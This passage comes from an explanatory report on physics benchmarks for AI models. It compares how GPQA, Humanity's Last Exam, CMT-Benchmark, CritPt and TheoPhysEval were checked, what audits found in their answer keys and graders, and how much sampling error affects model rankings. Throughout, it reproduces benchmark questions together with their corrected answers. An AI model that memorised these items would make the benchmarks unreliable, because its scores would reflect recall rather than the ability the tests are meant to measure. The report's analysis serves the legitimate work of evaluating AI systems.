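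Having two experts spend 15 minutes each on all 13,000 questions would have taken 6,500 hours and cost $650,000 at GPQA's rate of $100 an hour, more than the project's $500,000 prize pool for contributors. Checking only the final 2,500 would have cost about $125,000, though many of these questions probably take an expert longer than 15 minutes.

### CMT-Benchmark and CritPt

Research problems take even longer to solve, and CMT-Benchmark and CritPt report that reviewers read the solutions. Neither paper describes anyone solving a problem without first seeing its solution.

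For CMT-Benchmark, Pan and colleagues assembled a panel of postdocs and professors in condensed matter theory. Each author submitted a problem, its answer and a written explanation that other panel members could check. A shared spreadsheet ran each problem on four models and graded the responses, and authors used the results to make their problems harder and remove ambiguities. The spreadsheet also tested whether the grading program could read the author's own answer, since a physicist reading the solution would miss that kind of fault.

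After all four models had failed to solve a problem, another panel member checked that the problem and solution were correct. But a single reviewer who has read the explanation may adopt the author's assumptions without noticing. Pan and colleagues don't report how long the reviews took.

CritPt's review was much more extensive. According to Zhu and colleagues, everyone who wrote, coordinated, reviewed or edited its problems had a physics PhD or was working toward one. The submitted solutions were often more detailed than those in journal papers, with full derivations, code and occasionally a second way of reaching the answer. Each problem then went through three stages:

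- The author and the coordinators revised it, usually in three or more rounds and up to ten for the most complex problems. They also read model responses to find ambiguous wording and loopholes.
- Researchers in closely related areas reviewed the problem, and additional physicists checked its derivations and algebra.
- A science writer edited the final text for clarity.

The 40 hours of expert effort per challenge include writing it, so the time spent on checking is unclear from this figure. Other experts still found faults later that this process had missed.

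If a physicist needed 20 hours per challenge, blind-solving all 71 once would have taken 1,420 hours. At GPQA's rate, that would have cost $142,000, more than the total cost of GPQA. It would be cheaper to have someone solve only the checkpoints, or to blind-solve a random sample of challenges, as the auditors of Humanity's Last Exam did with its questions.

| Set | Reviewers | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
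| GPQA | Two experts and three skilled non-experts per question | Solve first, then comment | About 15 minutes per expert and over 35 per non-expert |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One to three people with graduate degrees, then organizers and selected reviewers | Read the question and solution; students solved samples in full | 3–5 minutes per first-round review |
| CMT-Benchmark | One other panel member | Read the problem and solution | Not reported |
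| CritPt | Coordinators, specialists in related areas and additional physicists | Read the solution and check its derivations | Over 40 hours per challenge, including writing |

### What each kind of check can catch

Some checking methods can't reveal certain faults, however much time reviewers spend. A reviewer could spend a day on the Basquin solution and find every line correct without asking whether another cycle limit was possible. Two blind solvers could both choose the keyed answer to the quantum-channel question without mentioning that its stem was wrong.

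| Fault | A check that can catch it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition or convention | Blind solving without options | Reading the solution, which supplies the missing assumption |
| Algebra mistake in the reference solution | Blind solving, or checking every line | A five-minute review |
| False statement in the stem that doesn't affect the choice of option | Careful reading by a specialist | Counting how many experts chose the key |
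| Key that solvers can find by elimination | Asking experts how they reached their answers | Counting how many experts chose the key |
| Misconception shared within a field | Solving by a different method, such as a numerical simulation | Two experts with the same training |
| Answer that is easy to find online | Attempts by non-experts with web access | Blind solving by experts who already know the topic |
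| Correct answer that the grader can't read | Running the key and equivalent forms of it through the grader | Any review of the physics alone |

One reviewer can combine several of these checks by solving the problem, then reading the reference solution and explaining every difference from their own. The reviewer must solve the problem first because someone who has read the solution can no longer solve it blind. The writer also needs a chance to act on what the reviewer finds. GPQA's second expert supplied the right correction for the quantum-channel question, but the process had no later step for making it.

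## What have experts found on re-examining published sets?

In the largest re-examination of published physics sets by outside experts, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, audited six sets in September 2026. They concluded that the published scores greatly understate how well leading models solve well-posed physics problems. The evidence for this is strong for some of the sets and much weaker for others.

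### How the audit worked

For four of the sets, reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to fail. The model had up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and each of the 100 PHYBench problems with public solutions. It had one attempt at each of 100 random text-only problems from PRISM-Physics and 100 from UGPhysics. The sets' graders accepted an answer to 252 of these 502 questions.

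The other 250 went to physics PhD students. They saw the question, the reference solution, one of the model's responses and a preliminary review by an AI, and then decided what had gone wrong:

| Set | Questions tried | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
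| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

By this count, the model was at fault in only 5% of the rejected cases. Nearly all the grader errors were on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules. One PRISM-Physics problem is about a diver slowing down in water. The grader gave the model's response zero even though its speeds, depth of 5.76 m and formula for depth over time matched the answer key, except that the model wrote $x(t)$ where the key has $x$.

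For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them. One specialist handled each question, outlined an approach before reading any reference solution, and repaired the question if it was faulty. They reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, found benchmark errors in 30, and repaired 29 of those. In CritPt they reviewed 56 of 70 challenges, because the team lacked experts for the rest, and found errors in 21, of which they repaired 19. CritPt's official solutions aren't public, so its reviewers also had to derive the answer keys.

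Ansari and colleagues then dropped the faulty questions that nobody had repaired and retested the models, using a language model to grade every set. The next table shows mean@4 scores before and after, except that CritPt's "before" scores are mean@5 and come from Artificial Analysis.

| Set | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2% | 39.5 → 87.6% | 46.5 → 89.9% |
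| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6% | 7.5 → 84.8% | 11.3 → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1% | 78.3 → 87.8% | 86.5 → 90.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7% | 47.0 → 75.7% | 41.0 → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2% | 53.5 → 85.2% | 50.5 → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5% | 28.6 → 78.2% | 17.7 → 54.6% |

### Three faulty questions

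Challenge 44 in CritPt is to find, to three decimal places, the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins on a honeycomb lattice interact with their neighbours. The problem set the interaction strength to 1 but omitted the formula for the energy. Some physicists write this formula with Pauli matrices $\sigma$ and others with spin operators $S = \sigma/2$. Each term multiplies two of these operators, so the second convention gives a quarter of the energy, and nothing in the problem indicated which to use. The reviewer added the formula, with Pauli matrices.

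A question in Humanity's Last Exam has a sound stem and a wrong answer key. One observer sees four stars with equal angles between every pair. Another observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$ as the second observer sees it. For light of energies $E_i$ and $E_j$ from two stars, relativity makes $E_iE_j(1-\cos\theta_{ij})$ the same for every observer. In the ratio

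$$\frac{(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})}{(1-\cos\theta_{34})(1-\cos\theta_{12})}$$

each star appears once on the top and once on the bottom, so the energies cancel and both observers get the same value. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so that value is 1. The answer is therefore

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{12}}{1-\cos\theta_{23}} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt2/2} = 2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.59.$$

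GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. The answer key was $-\sqrt2$, which came from an arithmetic slip at the end of a correct derivation. A reader can see that the key is wrong without knowing relativity, because $1-\cos\theta$ is never negative and so the ratio can't be either.

The CMT-Benchmark example had faults in both the stem and the key. It describes quantum spins that tend to align with their neighbours, with one field pushing them sideways and another pushing them along the direction of alignment, and asks the solver to pick the true statements from a list. The key marked as true a statement that the average product of two spins falls to zero as the distance between them grows. But the second field tilts all the spins the same way, so the average product approaches the square of the average spin, and only the difference between the two falls to zero. The model was right to reject the statement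 as written.

The reviewer rewrote the statement to refer to that difference, specified a one-dimensional chain, and changed the key from "a; c" to "a; b; c". The model then answered correctly. Ansari and colleagues say that their repairs don't make the physics easier, and that seems clearly true of challenge 44. In the chain problem, however, the solver no longer has to notice the difference between the two quantities, although the question's author probably never meant to test that.

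### Where the higher scores come from

A score can rise because the model gets credit for more answers or because the total number of questions shrinks. Multiplying each of GPT-5.6-Sol's scores by the number of questions separates the two:

| Set | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5 of 100 | 78.5 of 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0 of 100 | 70.0 of 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0 of 100 | 75.5 of 82 |
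| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 95.5 of 202 | 91.3 of 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30.5 of 50 | 42.8 of 49 |
| CritPt | 22.6 of 70 | 47.3 of 54 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model got credit for over 50 more answers even though there were fewer questions. Only the change of grader can explain most of this increase. The PhD students' verdicts suggest that the new grader wasn't too lenient. On PHYBench, the original grader had accepted answers to 44 questions within five attempts, and the students judged 40 of the rejected responses to be correct. That makes 84 of the 87 remaining questions, or 97%, compared with a pass@4 of 95% under the new grader.

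The "before" score on PRISM-Physics is less certain than the table suggests. In the run that selected cases for review, the original grader accepted 26 of 100 answers from a single attempt each, twice the 13.0% in the table. The two runs had different settings, but both figures are far below 94.6%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the model got slightly fewer questions right after the audit than before. Its score rose by 31 points only because the audit removed 86 questions. The smaller rise on UGPhysics also came only from removing questions.

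Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solves a question correctly when the answer key is wrong, so the removed questions aren't just ones it can't do. The star question is an example. But unlike with CMT-Benchmark, they didn't correct the 86 questions and score the model on them, so nobody knows how many it would have solved. Its score on all 202 could be anywhere from 45%, if it had solved none of them, to 88%, if it had solved them all.

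Reviewing only the failures also biases the score upward. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and 20 of the 100 contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, half of them among the failures. Reviewing every question would remove all 20 and leave the score at 40 out of 80, still 50%. Reviewing only the failures would remove ten and raise the score to 50 out of 90, or 56%.

GPT-5.6-Sol had already matched the answer key at least once on 104 of the 116 questions that remained in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Nobody reviewed those 104, so any wrong answer that happened to match a wrong key is still counted as correct. Results on CMT-Benchmark suggest that some of the 104 are faulty. Only 20 of CMT-Benchmark's original questions had no benchmark error, yet the model averaged 30.5 answers marked correct, so on average at least ten of those must have been on faulty questions.

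Selecting cases by one model's failures also favours that model. The gap between GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 on these physics questions was 0.3 points before the audit and 3 points after it. Fable 5 lost about seven right answers and GPT-5.6-Sol about four. Some of this may be chance, but the removed questions could include ones that Fable 5 answered correctly and GPT-5.6-Sol did not.

In CMT-Benchmark, the specialists reviewed every question and the grader stayed the same, so this problem doesn't arise. The 12 extra correct answers come from the new question wording and answer keys, apart from some variation between runs.

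### How reliable were the reviewers?

Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected responses and disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled each disagreement. In 34 cases, the students differed only on whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, one student blamed the model and the other didn't. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, at most 34 of the 250 responses (14%) would be model errors, so the disagreements don't change the finding that most of the rejections weren't the model's fault.

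The effect on an individual score can be larger. On Humanity's Last Exam, 13 of the disagreements were over whether the benchmark or the model was wrong. If all 13 had been model errors, and the model had failed those questions again, its corrected score could have been as low as 71% instead of 79%.

These limits depend on the reviewers being right when they agreed. But both students who checked a question saw the same AI-written review of it, so an error in that review could have misled both. They also had to choose one of three labels, none of which was "unsure".

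The use of AI matters more on CritPt, where specialists could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves, and each question had only one reviewer. A specialist who relied on a model while deriving an answer key might repeat that model's mistake, and another model that made the same mistake would then get credit for it.

Before the specialists changed any CritPt stems, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges when graded with the specialists' keys. Artificial Analysis credited it with 22.6 correct answers on all 70 challenges. Even if all of those were among the 56, its score on them would be only 40%. Repairing the stems raised the 82.6% score by only five points, so missing conventions like the one in challenge 44 explain little of the difference. The official keys may be wrong, the official grader may reject correct answers, or the new keys may be too close to what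 models tend to answer. The two runs may also have given the model different tools.

Ansari and colleagues suspect the grading because they had seen similar errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it without the official solutions. They acknowledge that repairs involve judgement, that scores before and after the repairs may not be strictly comparable, and that nobody has measured a corrected score on the full set. Still, even if GPT-5.6-Sol failed all 14 challenges outside the audit, it would score 69% by the new keys, more than twice its published score.

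In a separate correction for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, experts rewrote 31 of CritPt's 71 problem statements because they were underspecified or ambiguous or had typos. Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts on the corrected version, according to Ansari and colleagues. The share of faulty statements, 44%, is close to the 38% that the Yale audit found, which is good evidence that many of the statements were unclear. It's weaker evidence about the answers, because Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader and kept its corrected version internal, so outsiders can't compare its answer keys with Yale's.

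### Other audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions, across every subject. Outside experts judged each question, answer and reference solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Staff experts at Alibaba made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Where a question seemed fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, models suggested others, and the staff experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are in a separate group because nobody could establish whether they were valid.

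The physics questions did poorly, mostly because the experts couldn't reach a verdict on them. Among the questions that weren't accepted unchanged, they judged only 30% of the physics stems and fewer than 30% of the physics answers to be valid, and they marked most of the rest "uncertain" rather than wrong. In mathematics, they judged 60% of the answers right and 37% wrong, leaving very few uncertain.

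This makes the Yale figure of 86 benchmark errors harder to interpret. The Yale students had no "uncertain" label for questions that depend on an unfamiliar convention, so they may have counted some of these as faulty. Their 86 are also 43% of the 202 physics questions, well above the 15.4% disagreement rate that Humanity's Last Exam estimated across all subjects. Physics questions may have more errors than those in other subjects, or the two groups of reviewers may have had different standards for what a question can leave unstated.

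Of the physics answers in which Zhai and colleagues could identify a fault, 80% were plainly incorrect. Most faults in the physics problem statements (57%) were ambiguities or contradictions. Both percentages are based on few cases. One of the incorrect answers was about an exciton, an electron bound to the positively charged gap it leaves in a material. The original solution confused the binding energy with two other energies and got a negative value for the Rydberg energy $R$, which sets the scale of the binding and must be positive. In the revised solution, the lowest state has a binding energy of 2 eV. The binding energy of state $n$ in a two-dimensional material is $R/(n-\tfrac12)^2$, so $R = 2 \times \tfrac14 = 0.5$ eV, and the third state has a binding energy of $0.5/2.5^2 = 0.08$ eV.

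On questions with a revised stem or answer, the models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. The rise was largest in physics and in biology and medicine. The same questions were scored before and after revision, so the gain doesn't come from removing ones that models fail. But models helped propose the revisions, which could have biased some of the new answers toward what models usually say. On the full set, including the unchanged questions, scores rose by about 8 to 12 points.

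An earlier audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, covered chemistry and biology. It combined human review with AI analysis of the scientific literature and concluded that about 29% of the answers in those subjects were wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers put the figure at 18% in their own review, so estimates can differ widely even within a subject. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. Reviewers can check published facts against the literature, but a physics calculation with made-up numbers usually has no published answer, so they have to redo the derivation.

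The makers have also tried to correct the set. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, they ran a bounty programme for reporting errors until March 2025 and removed every correctly reported error. The later audits found many errors that volunteers had missed. The makers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version updated with corrections from outside experts. Its September 2026 release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from an unpublished pool, so a change in a model's score could come from either the corrections or the harder questions.

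They have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HLE-Diamond and a second version of CritPt among the components of the company's current index.

### Finding suspect questions from response patterns

Experts can't reread every question, so Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-annotated a sample of 5,700, an average of 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The re-annotated set, MMLU-Redux, includes conceptual, high-school and college physics. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. Because one subject can have such a high error rate, the average across MMLU is a poor guide to its physics questions. Even the estimate for a single subject is rough, since with 100 questions and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error would be 3 percentage points.

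Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' scores to decide which questions experts should read first. Their method assumes that a test measures one ability, $\theta$, and that a model's results on different questions are otherwise independent. Let $X_j$ be 1 if a model gets question $j$ right and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_j(\theta)$ be its chance of success. Then for two questions $j$ and $k$,

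$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(p_j(\theta),\, p_k(\theta)\big) \ge 0.$$

The covariance can't be negative because both chances rise with ability. So if the models that do well on one question tend to do badly on the others, either the assumptions are wrong or the question may be flawed.

They measure this with the tetrachoric correlation. It treats each right or wrong result as a sign of whether some hidden, normally distributed quantity is above a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden quantities for two questions are correlated. When half of the models get each question right, it has a simple form,

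$$\rho = \sin\!\big(2\pi(P-\tfrac14)\big),$$

where $P$ is the share of models that get both right.

Suppose 80 models attempt the rolling-cylinder problem and a second, sound problem. Thirty get both right, thirty get both wrong, ten get only the cylinder problem right, and ten get only the second right. Then $P = 30/80$ and $\rho = 0.71$. Now suppose the answer key for the cylinder problem wrongly gives the sphere's speed, 5.29 m/s, and all 40 models that missed the problem answered 5.29 m/s. Every model's mark on that problem is then reversed. Only the ten models that solved just the second problem are now marked right on both, so $P = 10/80$ and $\rho = -0.71$.

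For each question, Truong and colleagues average this correlation over all the other questions in the test, and experts review the 50 that look most suspicious. Across nine benchmarks, as many as 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the expert found 16 flawed questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. Some of the flaws were in the grading. For one problem, the grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

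Two other statistics work similarly. One is the correlation between the score on a question and the total score, and the other compares a question's covariances with what chance would produce. The three statistics flagged different questions on GSM8K, and none flagged every question known to be flawed. They also flag some sound questions. For example, a problem that needs an unusual skill can correlate negatively with the rest of the test because the models that are best overall lack that skill.

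None of the nine benchmarks is a physics set, and the method would probably work less well on open-answer physics. In the cylinder example, it worked only because weaker models reached the same wrong value as the key. If the key had contained an arbitrary slip, like the $-\sqrt2$ in the star problem, no model would have matched it. All the models would have scored zero on that question, and identical scores can't correlate with anything. The method also needs many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations, whereas TPBench's first evaluation had ten models.

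For these cases, their other suggestion is more useful, which is to have a language model flag flaws for a person to confirm. They gave the model each question with its answer key and some sample responses. When they tried this with OpenAI's o1 on 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of its flags were correct. About 30 of the questions had flaws, but nearly all were grading problems, which are much easier to recognize than a mistake in a long derivation.

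Correcting a test can also change how models rank. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the earlier revision and second after it.

### The faults that recur

The same few kinds of fault turn up in sets by different makers. Most of them needed no advanced physics to find:

| Fault | Example | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | CritPt's challenge 44 doesn't define its spin operators | Two experts solve it without seeing the key and compare answers |
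| Missing data | A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or speed | Someone tries to solve exactly the text that models receive |
| Imprecise wording | A UGPhysics question asks if a lightly damped particle can return to equilibrium sooner. The key says no, but it can if it may overshoot | An expert reads the responses of strong models that contradict the key |
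| Slip at the end of a solution | The negative ratio in the star question | Checking the sign and rough size of the final answer |
| Wrong formula in the key | A PHYBench key for the speed of a moving medium always equals zero | Substituting numbers into the key |
| Wrong physical claim | The CMT-Benchmark key says that the average product of distant spins vanishes | Calculating a small case numerically |
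| Correct option lost | Some MMLU questions had five options in the original source, and cutting them to four removed the right one | Comparing each adapted question with its source |
| Grader rejects an equivalent answer | The diver in PRISM-Physics | Putting rewritten versions of each key through the grader |

The last check also takes the least work, because a program can do most of it. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics account for 88 of the 95 grader errors in the Yale audit, and many of those errors involved rearranged expressions that a computer algebra system could have generated before release.

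## Can these sets still tell strong models apart?

Even a test with no faults stops ranking models once they all get nearly everything right. GPQA Diamond has reached that point. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 96.1% at "max". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the set from its main index because models had saturated it.

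Vals AI, another evaluator, has archived its results page, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), and no longer runs the set on new models. Its last table, from 1 September, therefore has no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.6-Sol by 95.45% to 95.20%, a gap of half a question out of 198. Half questions are presumably possible because each model answers the set under two kinds of prompt. Fifteen models from seven developers are within three points of the top score.

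Scores on CritPt are much lower. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the original version, with 35.7% at "xhigh", 35.4% at "max" and 32.9% at "high". These runs use all 70 problems and no agent harness (a program that lets a model use tools). In the essay *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026), who co-wrote the Yale audit, reports that GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6-Sol's 32%. Faulty questions and grading are a likely reason newer models have gained so little.

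Models can run code on the revised version, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of the 70 problems in its index, leaving out 30 that seven frontier models each solved in all five attempts. Each of those seven models must therefore score at least 43% (30 of 70) on the full revised set, more than any model scores on the original.

A harder test can separate models that GPQA Diamond can't. The next table shows each model's GPQA score from Vals AI, its original CritPt score from Artificial Analysis, and its corrected CritPt score on the 54 challenges that Ansari and colleagues kept.

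| Model | GPQA Diamond | CritPt, original | CritPt, corrected | Tools on corrected CritPt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.2% | 32.3% | 87.5% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.2% | 28.6% | 78.2% | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 92.9% | 23.4% | 66.7% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 17.7% | 54.6% | No |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.4% | 15.4% | 40.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 5.4% | 28.2% | No |

The six models' scores are within 9 points of each other on GPQA Diamond but span 59 points on the corrected CritPt. Access to tools explains some of that spread, but the scores of the four models that had tools still span 47 points. The six models rank in the same order on the original CritPt as on the corrected version, so a faulty test can rank models correctly even when it badly understates what they can do.

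### How large is the sampling error?

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score contains the model's true accuracy about 95% of the time. For a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.6-Sol's 87.5% on the corrected CritPt, those margins are

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.96\times0.04}{198}} = 2.7\ \text{points}, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.875\times0.125}{54}} = 8.8\ \text{points}.$$

So the first score is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 93% to 99%, and the second with 79% to 96%.

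These margins are too wide for comparing two models that answered the same questions. An easy sample raises both scores, so the comparison depends only on the questions that one model solves and the other misses. If the first model alone solves $b$ of the $n$ questions and the second alone solves $c$, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

If one model gets 190 of the 198 GPQA questions right and another gets 184, the first leads by 3.0 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the lead could easily be luck. But if the models differ on only eight questions, seven of which favour the first model, a question-by-question comparison gives a standard error of $\sqrt{8}/198$, or 1.4 points, and the lead is about twice that. If they differ on 24 questions, split 15 to 9, the standard error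 is 2.5 points, and comparing question by question is no more precise than comparing the two scores.

This method needs results for each question, but the original CritPt's grading server gives only total scores. The method also shows that cutting CritPt v2 to its hard subset doesn't help separate the models used to choose that subset. A lead of four problems grows from 5.7 percentage points on the full 70 problems to 10 on the subset of 40, but the standard error grows by the same factor.

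### Why more attempts don't replace more items

Repeated attempts average out a model's run-to-run variation but not the error from the choice of test questions, which is usually larger.

GPT-5.6-Sol made four attempts at each of the 54 challenges in the corrected CritPt. The counts that Ansari and colleagues report imply that it never solved three of them, solved three others once each, and succeeded in 186 of 192 attempts at the remaining 48. It nearly always solves or nearly always fails most of the challenges, so a fifth attempt would add little information.

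| Design | Responses | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 54 challenges, one attempt each | 54 | ±9 points |
| 54 challenges, four attempts each | 216 | ±8 points |
| 54 challenges, unlimited attempts | – | ±7 points |
| 216 challenges, one attempt each | 216 | ±4 points |

The second and fourth designs cost the same to run, and the fourth has about half the margin of error. But it would need 162 more vetted research-level challenges, so evaluators usually settle for more attempts instead.

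### What strong models still get wrong

From the 462 questions in their six corrected sets, Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. They describe three common patterns.

In the first, the model answers a related question instead of the one asked. One problem from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of some Feynman diagrams, the drawings that physicists use to organize calculations in quantum field theory. A diagram's symmetry factor counts the rearrangements that leave it unchanged. In all four attempts, the model found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then added their reciprocals and got about 0.09. The reciprocals are the more familiar quantity because physicists divide each diagram by its factor when calculating.

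The second pattern is overlooking a case that the question allows. In a CMT-Benchmark problem about electrons on a lattice, all four attempts accepted the claim that the system is superconducting. That claim is true for only part of the question's range of the hopping strength $t$, which sets how readily electrons move between sites. The range includes $t=0$, where electrons can still form pairs but can't move, so the system can't superconduct.

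In the third pattern, the model applies a correct result outside its scope. In another problem from Humanity's Last Exam, a projectile explodes in flight, and all four attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to the fragments' landing points. The centre of mass continues along the original path while all the fragments are in the air, but if they land at different times, their landing points are not their positions at any one moment.

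For example, a shell is 20 m up and moving horizontally at 10 m/s when it splits into equal halves, one thrown upward at 15 m/s and the other downward at 15 m/s. With $g = 10$ m/s², the intact shell would have landed after 2 s, 20 m away horizontally. The lower half lands after 1 s at 10 m, and the upper half after 4 s at 40 m. Their average landing distance is 25 m, but the centre-of-mass shortcut gives 20 m.

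Some of the 45 questions may still be faulty. Nineteen come from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and at least seven of those are among the 104 that nobody reviewed. The examples above are more convincing because the mistake is visible in the model's reasoning.

### TheoPhysEval

The most demanding recent test of closed physics problems is TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems from October 2026. It began when Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a frontier model a problem he had solved but never published. The model failed but did better than he expected, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems.

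*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) required each problem to relate to current research and to have a known answer that was easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used results from their notes. More often, contributors changed the conditions of a calculation in one of their recent papers and solved it again. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. Contributors tried to write the hardest problems they could, but the team kept problems that agents could solve.

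One problem asks for the Page time of a model black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out. A published paper treats the same setup in five spacetime dimensions, while the problem uses four. The solver has to find or remember the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically near points where they become singular. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem.

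To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the team made every answer numerical. For a problem about axions (hypothetical particles) turning into light, they gave specific masses and a coupling strength and asked for the rates. They also supplied values for some irrelevant quantities.

Each of the five agents was a language model in a harness that let it write and run code. It could also search the web on the realistic track, but not on the isolated one. Most problems had an eight-hour limit, with no cap on cost. Each agent ran once on each track.

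| Agent | Realistic track | Isolated track | Cost per problem, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with Codex | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 with Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list price |

On the realistic track, Astra solved every problem that any other agent solved, plus three that Opus missed. If Astra and Opus were equally good, three differing results would all favour the same agent a quarter of the time ($2\times0.5^3$), so this is weak evidence that Astra is better. Astra and Gemini differed on 15 problems, all in Astra's favour, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 comparisons. Both calculations assume that the problems are independent, which isn't fully true. For example, GLM made an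 early sign error that spread through several linked problems and largely explains why it did worse with web access.

Web access made little difference to the other scores. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the research literature, because some problems use notation that a person would have to look up in a particular paper. So an agent can still rely on a memorized method, as it can with numeric variants.

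The answer keys needed correcting here too. Kagan-Kans reports that Astra initially scored nearly 90%. The team then took several of Astra's apparent errors back to the contributors, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra had been right each time. Checking only the disagreements favours Astra, as it favoured GPT-5.6-Sol in the Yale audit, but probably not by much, because two wrong derivations rarely lead to the same number.

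The one problem that no agent solved was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. It depends on wordplay in the prompt, and its writer knew the equation before drawing the curve. Some of the weaker agents' errors resemble those in the Yale audit. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Even Opus once used the starting conditions from a paper it had found online instead of those in the prompt, a mistake it didn't make without web access.

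TheoPhysEval can still separate mid-range agents, but the best agents already score close to the maximum. Raju doesn't plan a second edition, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

### From closed problems to research

Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this kind had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but they made much less progress in physics and didn't fully solve any of the problems.

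This is compatible with a score of 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, because an expert has already made the hardest decisions for each problem, choosing a question that known methods can answer and confirming that the answer exists. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist normally reaches such a calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory, asking a good question about it and turning that question into something calculable. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is still interesting. The team says from experience, without being able to quantify it, that current agents are poor at this.

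Sous's example of the earlier steps is Robert Laughlin's 1983 explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect, a collective behaviour of electrons. Laughlin guessed a wavefunction with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour. No computer could have handled the direct calculation. Benchmark writers could ask for a property of this wavefunction, but only because Laughlin had already thought of it. Sous adds that in longer projects, models still drift, lose track of what they have established and have difficulty finding the next useful step.

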